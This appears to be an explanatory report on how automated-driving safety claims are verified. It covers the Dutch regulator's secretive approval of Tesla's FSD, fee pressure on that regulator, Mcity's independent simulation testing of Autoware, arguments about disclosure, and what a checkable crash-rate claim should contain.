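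FSD did not fit the existing European rules, so Tesla applied for an exemption under Article 39, a procedure for new technology. Among other things, it asked for permission to let the car start manoeuvres by itself while the driver's hands were off the wheel, on highways and other roads. It also asked to let the car exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes a substantial review. The agency carried out more than 1,000 test runs, and testing on tracks and public roads, including in extreme weather, took over 3,000 hours. It also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with FSD with data from recent Teslas without it. RDW's own data experts checked Tesla's statistical analysis and data collection. Since the approval, Tesla has had to report every month instead of every year.

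No American regulator has described a comparable check of FSD, but 1.8 million kilometres is too short to measure a crash rate. Tesla's manually driven cars in Europe would average about 0.9 crashes over that distance at the rate the company later published, with a 42 per cent chance of none. RDW's conclusion must therefore depend mainly on how the cars behaved in tests.

Tesla's European studies had the same problem. The company sent regulators an "evidence dashboard" that used substitutes for crashes, such as hard braking, sharp cornering, honking and how often drivers signalled. Seven researchers reviewed the studies for Reuters. They thought that honking and signalling were poor guides to danger, and that hard braking was a better one but had no well-established link to crash rates. They also objected that professional test drivers drove the FSD cars while ordinary owners drove the others.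 All seven said the studies gave no evidence for Tesla's central claim that FSD prevents fatal crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026).

Tesla also reported no safety-critical events in over 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities. Each test involved one feature, such as a crossing or traffic light. Cars passed 98.9 per cent of the 6,974 roundabout tests. At that rate, a commuter who used four roundabouts a day would see a failure about every three weeks, though evidently not a dangerous one. The results are useful, but Tesla designed and scored the tests itself.

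#### What RDW kept secret

RDW will not publish its test results or say how it judged them. It told Reuters that doing so would violate Tesla's commercial secrets (*Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*). Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has helped write European rules on automated driving, saw no reason why the test details could not be public.

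Outsiders can't tell which conclusion RDW reached. In April it called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it made the weaker claim that FSD was "at least as safe". RDW published no data to support either statement.

In June the agency also said that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It did not define "relevant". At the crash rate Tesla later reported for FSD in Europe, there would be nearly three crashes over that distance. The Dutch result may be due to luck, or RDW may leave out crashes that other drivers caused.

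The figures Tesla gave European officials included the disputed American ones. In November 2024 it sent RDW a link to its safety report and claimed that more use of FSD "leads to safer roads". Soon after the Dutch approval, a Tesla policy manager emailed Swedish regulators a presentation with the seven-times claim and the claim about 32,000 lives, according to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026). RDW replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics", and a Swedish official said his agency looked beyond headline figures.

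Some evidence supports those answers. The Norwegian road authority, which has seen data from the Dutch review, told drivers that Tesla's published statistics indicate more safety than those data do. But the public can't see how large the difference is, and Greece's regulator publicly cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" when explaining why it meant to approve FSD.

RDW itself has warned that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. If so, regulators can learn little about the version Europeans drive from Tesla's North American crash counts, which are by far the largest body of evidence in its application.

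#### Who pays the examiner

Carmakers in Europe pay for the reviews of their own products. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* that in April 2025 Tesla objected to a €365,000 invoice from RDW covering five months. Tesla complained of the "extremely high cost" and refused to pay until it had an hour-by-hour account of everyone's time. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the agency might reduce its effort. Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough without an inspector travelling to watch, and RDW offered to observe some of the tests remotely.

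Five experts on regulation who read the emails for Reuters had concerns about RDW's impartiality. RDW says such contact is routine and does not affect its independence. The emails don't show that RDW reached the wrong conclusion, and remote observation may be adequate for some tests. But a regulator that has to justify each hour to the company it is examining has a reason to look less closely, which a fixed fee would remove.

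Other countries have relied heavily on the Dutch review, and by October eight EU members allowed FSD. EU-wide approval needs the votes of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. A *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an advocacy group, gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote and notes that Tesla now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving". Germany's transport minister supports fast approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). The committee meets in private, and ETSC complains in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that outsiders have no formal way to ask questions.

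Critics have had more influence on speeding, which anyone in the car can check on the speedometer. France's transport minister said in July that the country would not approve FSD in its current form, partly because of speeding. In November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut how far the software may exceed the speed limit from 50 to 10 per cent, as Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. In a 50 km/h zone, that lowers the maximum from 75 to 55 km/h. Critics can't find a similar fault in the test results because they are not allowed to read them.

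### Independent testing

Henry Liu, who criticised Waymo's studies for lacking independent analysis, has been developing a test that outsiders could run. His team at the University of Michigan's Mcity centre tried it on Autoware.Universe, free software for Level 4 driving. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the results in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*.

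Half of the assessment resembles a driving test. It covers 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic and responding to a car that cuts in. For the cut-in test, the researchers took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and worked out how hard the following car had to brake in each. A case is high-risk if it requires harder braking than 99 per cent of human drivers used in such events, but the researchers leave out cases that no human could handle. The software attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

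Autoware passed six of the 14. It hit a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk in 79 per cent of cases, and collided in 71 per cent of cases in which an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. It achieved several of the passes by being extremely cautious. For example, after a pedestrian had crossed at a crosswalk, the car usually waited several more seconds before moving.

The other half estimates a crash rate by simulating whole trips among other traffic. Serious danger is so rare that a realistic simulation would waste nearly all its time on uneventful driving, so the researchers make the other vehicles behave dangerously much more often than they really do. They then correct for this by giving each crash less weight:

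crash rate = sum of crash weights ÷ simulated miles

Suppose the simulation makes a certain dangerous manoeuvre 1,000 times as common as in real traffic. Each resulting crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash. Fifty such crashes in 10,000 simulated miles give an estimated rate of 0.05 crashes per 10,000 miles, or one per 200,000 miles.

Autoware's estimated rate was about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The simulation also exposed a fault that made the car stop unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and the software's developers fixed it. Nobody had told the researchers to look for this fault, so its discovery is a good argument for outside testing.

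The estimate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. When the researchers simulated ordinary human drivers, they got 2.93 crashes per million miles, very close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. This is reassuring, but simulated drivers who crash at the right rate may still react unrealistically to an unfamiliar robotaxi. The trial was also limited to daytime, dry weather and roads with a 30 mph limit, and the 14 skills correspond to crash types that make up 63 per cent of crashes in the local county.

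Liu's team could run Autoware in a simulator because anyone can download it. To do the same with Tesla's or Waymo's software, they would need the company's cooperation. They also tested a Model 3 running FSD 12.5.5 on two of the 14 skills at Mcity's test track, and it passed both. The researchers knew that testing two skills on an old version was far too little to judge FSD. They wanted to show that the method worked with a real car.

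NHTSA may eventually adopt something similar. A planned federal rule, listed by the Office of Management and Budget, would seek comment on "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests of automated driving and on ways to track safety. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing requirements for how automated cars behave. A repeatable test is fair to every company, but a company can train its software to pass it. Liu's simulated trips are harder to prepare for because the dangerous situations differ each time.

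### The objections

#### Trade secrets

Companies have secrets to protect, including their code, training data and sensor recordings. Publishing crash counts and mileage exposes none of these. Waymo publishes both and has still become the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. Mileage broken down by city and month could reveal a company's plans for expansion, but delaying publication by a few months would make the data much less useful to rivals.

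California plans to bind its outside reviewers with confidentiality contracts for more sensitive material. This is reasonable as long as the reviewers can publish their conclusions and the totals behind them. Otherwise the public would again have to trust an official statement without seeing the supporting numbers, as it did with NHTSA's 40 per cent figure in 2017.

#### Cost

A review like RDW's would be a heavy burden for a start-up. At the disputed invoice's monthly rate, the full 18 months would have cost about €1.3 million, not counting the company's own work.

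Disclosure takes much less work. NHTSA estimates that complying with its crash-reporting order takes a total of 19,208 hours a year. The order covered 106 companies in May 2026, so an equal split would be about 180 hours each, or roughly a month of one person's time. Reporting mileage as well should add little work for a robotaxi company, which has to know where its cars are. It would be harder for carmakers whose customers' cars send back little data.

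The law could also require every company to report crashes and miles, but make only those that advertise their cars as safer than human drivers pay for an outside analysis. A small company that couldn't afford the analysis could leave the claim out of its advertising, and would probably have driven too few miles to support it anyway.

#### Misleading figures

People do misread published figures. For years, journalists and campaigners ranked companies by their disengagement reports, despite the DMV's warnings. Even the California State Assembly's paper misreads one. It notes that 58 per cent of automated-car crashes reported in the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, and says that such collisions contribute disproportionately to the total. But if there are few crashes overall, a large share of them can still be a small number, and Teoh and colleagues found no sign that Waymo's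 cars were hit from behind more often per mile than human drivers.

But the Assembly made its mistake because it had crash counts without mileage, and withholding more data would make such mistakes more common. The disengagement reports are a better example for those who favour secrecy, because they included mileage and still failed. They failed because each company decided for itself what to count. Some readers will misuse any figure, but a common definition makes their errors much easier to correct.

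#### NHTSA's early-warning system

NHTSA uses its order to detect defects early, not to compare companies. Keeping these purposes separate makes sense because a company that expects each report to lower its ranking will be tempted to report less, and the agency might then learn of a dangerous fault later. NHTSA also fears that reporting near misses would add to companies' work, and it says minor crashes are less likely to reveal anything it can act on.

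This is a strong argument against turning the crash form into a scorecard, but a weak one against collecting mileage. Companies could report their miles quarterly on a separate form, without changing which crashes they report or how soon. They are already tempted to under-report, because the public can count each company's crashes. Mileage figures would reduce that temptation for companies with large fleets, which currently look worse simply because they drive more.

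#### Lives lost to delay

If automated cars are safer than human drivers, more people die when something keeps those cars off the road. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blames lawyers who profit from crashes for obstructing safer cars, and Tesla's supporters have made similar complaints about European regulators.

The effect of a delay depends on how safe the cars are. Suppose a system would drive a billion miles a year, on roads where human drivers would cause 11 deaths over that distance. If the system halves the death rate, an 18-month delay leads to about eight more deaths, but if it doubles the rate, the same delay prevents about 16.

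This objection is strongest against approval before sale, especially for a system that already has a long record elsewhere. It hardly applies to disclosure, because the cars can keep driving while the company publishes its data. Waymo published its data while going from 7 million driverless miles to 271 million in less than three years.

Disclosure alone is therefore the easiest of these checks to justify for every company. It makes sense to add approval or independent testing where a mistake could hurt many people before it showed up in the crash figures, such as when a driverless system is about to expand from dozens of cars to thousands.

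### What a checkable claim would contain

A claim such as "seven times fewer crashes" needs at least the following details before anyone can check it:

| Detail | What the company should state |
|---|---|
| System and version | The software and hardware versions, the dates, and whether a human was supervising in the car or remotely |
| Crash definition | Which crashes count, how long after the system switches off they still count, and how the company learns of them |
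| Exposure by road type | Crashes and miles for highways and for other roads, in each area |
| Benchmark | Whose driving the system is compared with, using the same crash definition, similar roads and cars of similar age |
| Interval | The range of results that chance could explain, with the crash counts behind it |
| Outside access | Which independent analyst has the full crash list and mileage records, and is free to publish the result |

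Anyone with the crash counts can estimate the interval. If the system had *a* crashes and the benchmark group had *b*, the 95 per cent range for the ratio of their crash rates runs approximately from

ratio ÷ e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)) to ratio × e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

Suppose a system has 20 crashes in 40 million miles and the benchmark group has 100 in 100 million. The system's crash rate is half the benchmark's, but the range for that ratio is 0.31 to 0.81, so the company could honestly claim a reduction of between 19 and 69 per cent. The formula is unreliable when either count is very small, and it does not correct for a badly chosen benchmark.

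An outside analyst is needed mainly for problems that no formula can detect, such as missing crashes. The analyst could take 200 serious crashes involving the company's cars from police records and look for them in the company's list. If 180 were there, the company would probably be learning of about 90 per cent of its serious crashes, and the analyst could adjust the crash rate to account for the rest. Fatal crashes would need a separate check, because a destroyed car is less likely to send data.

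Tesla could meet most of this specification now. Its submission to European regulators already gives crash counts, road types, a benchmark of manually driven Teslas and 95 per cent ranges. Dudley Curtis of ETSC told Reuters that Tesla should next "give the data to a university, have it independently verified by a qualified researcher".
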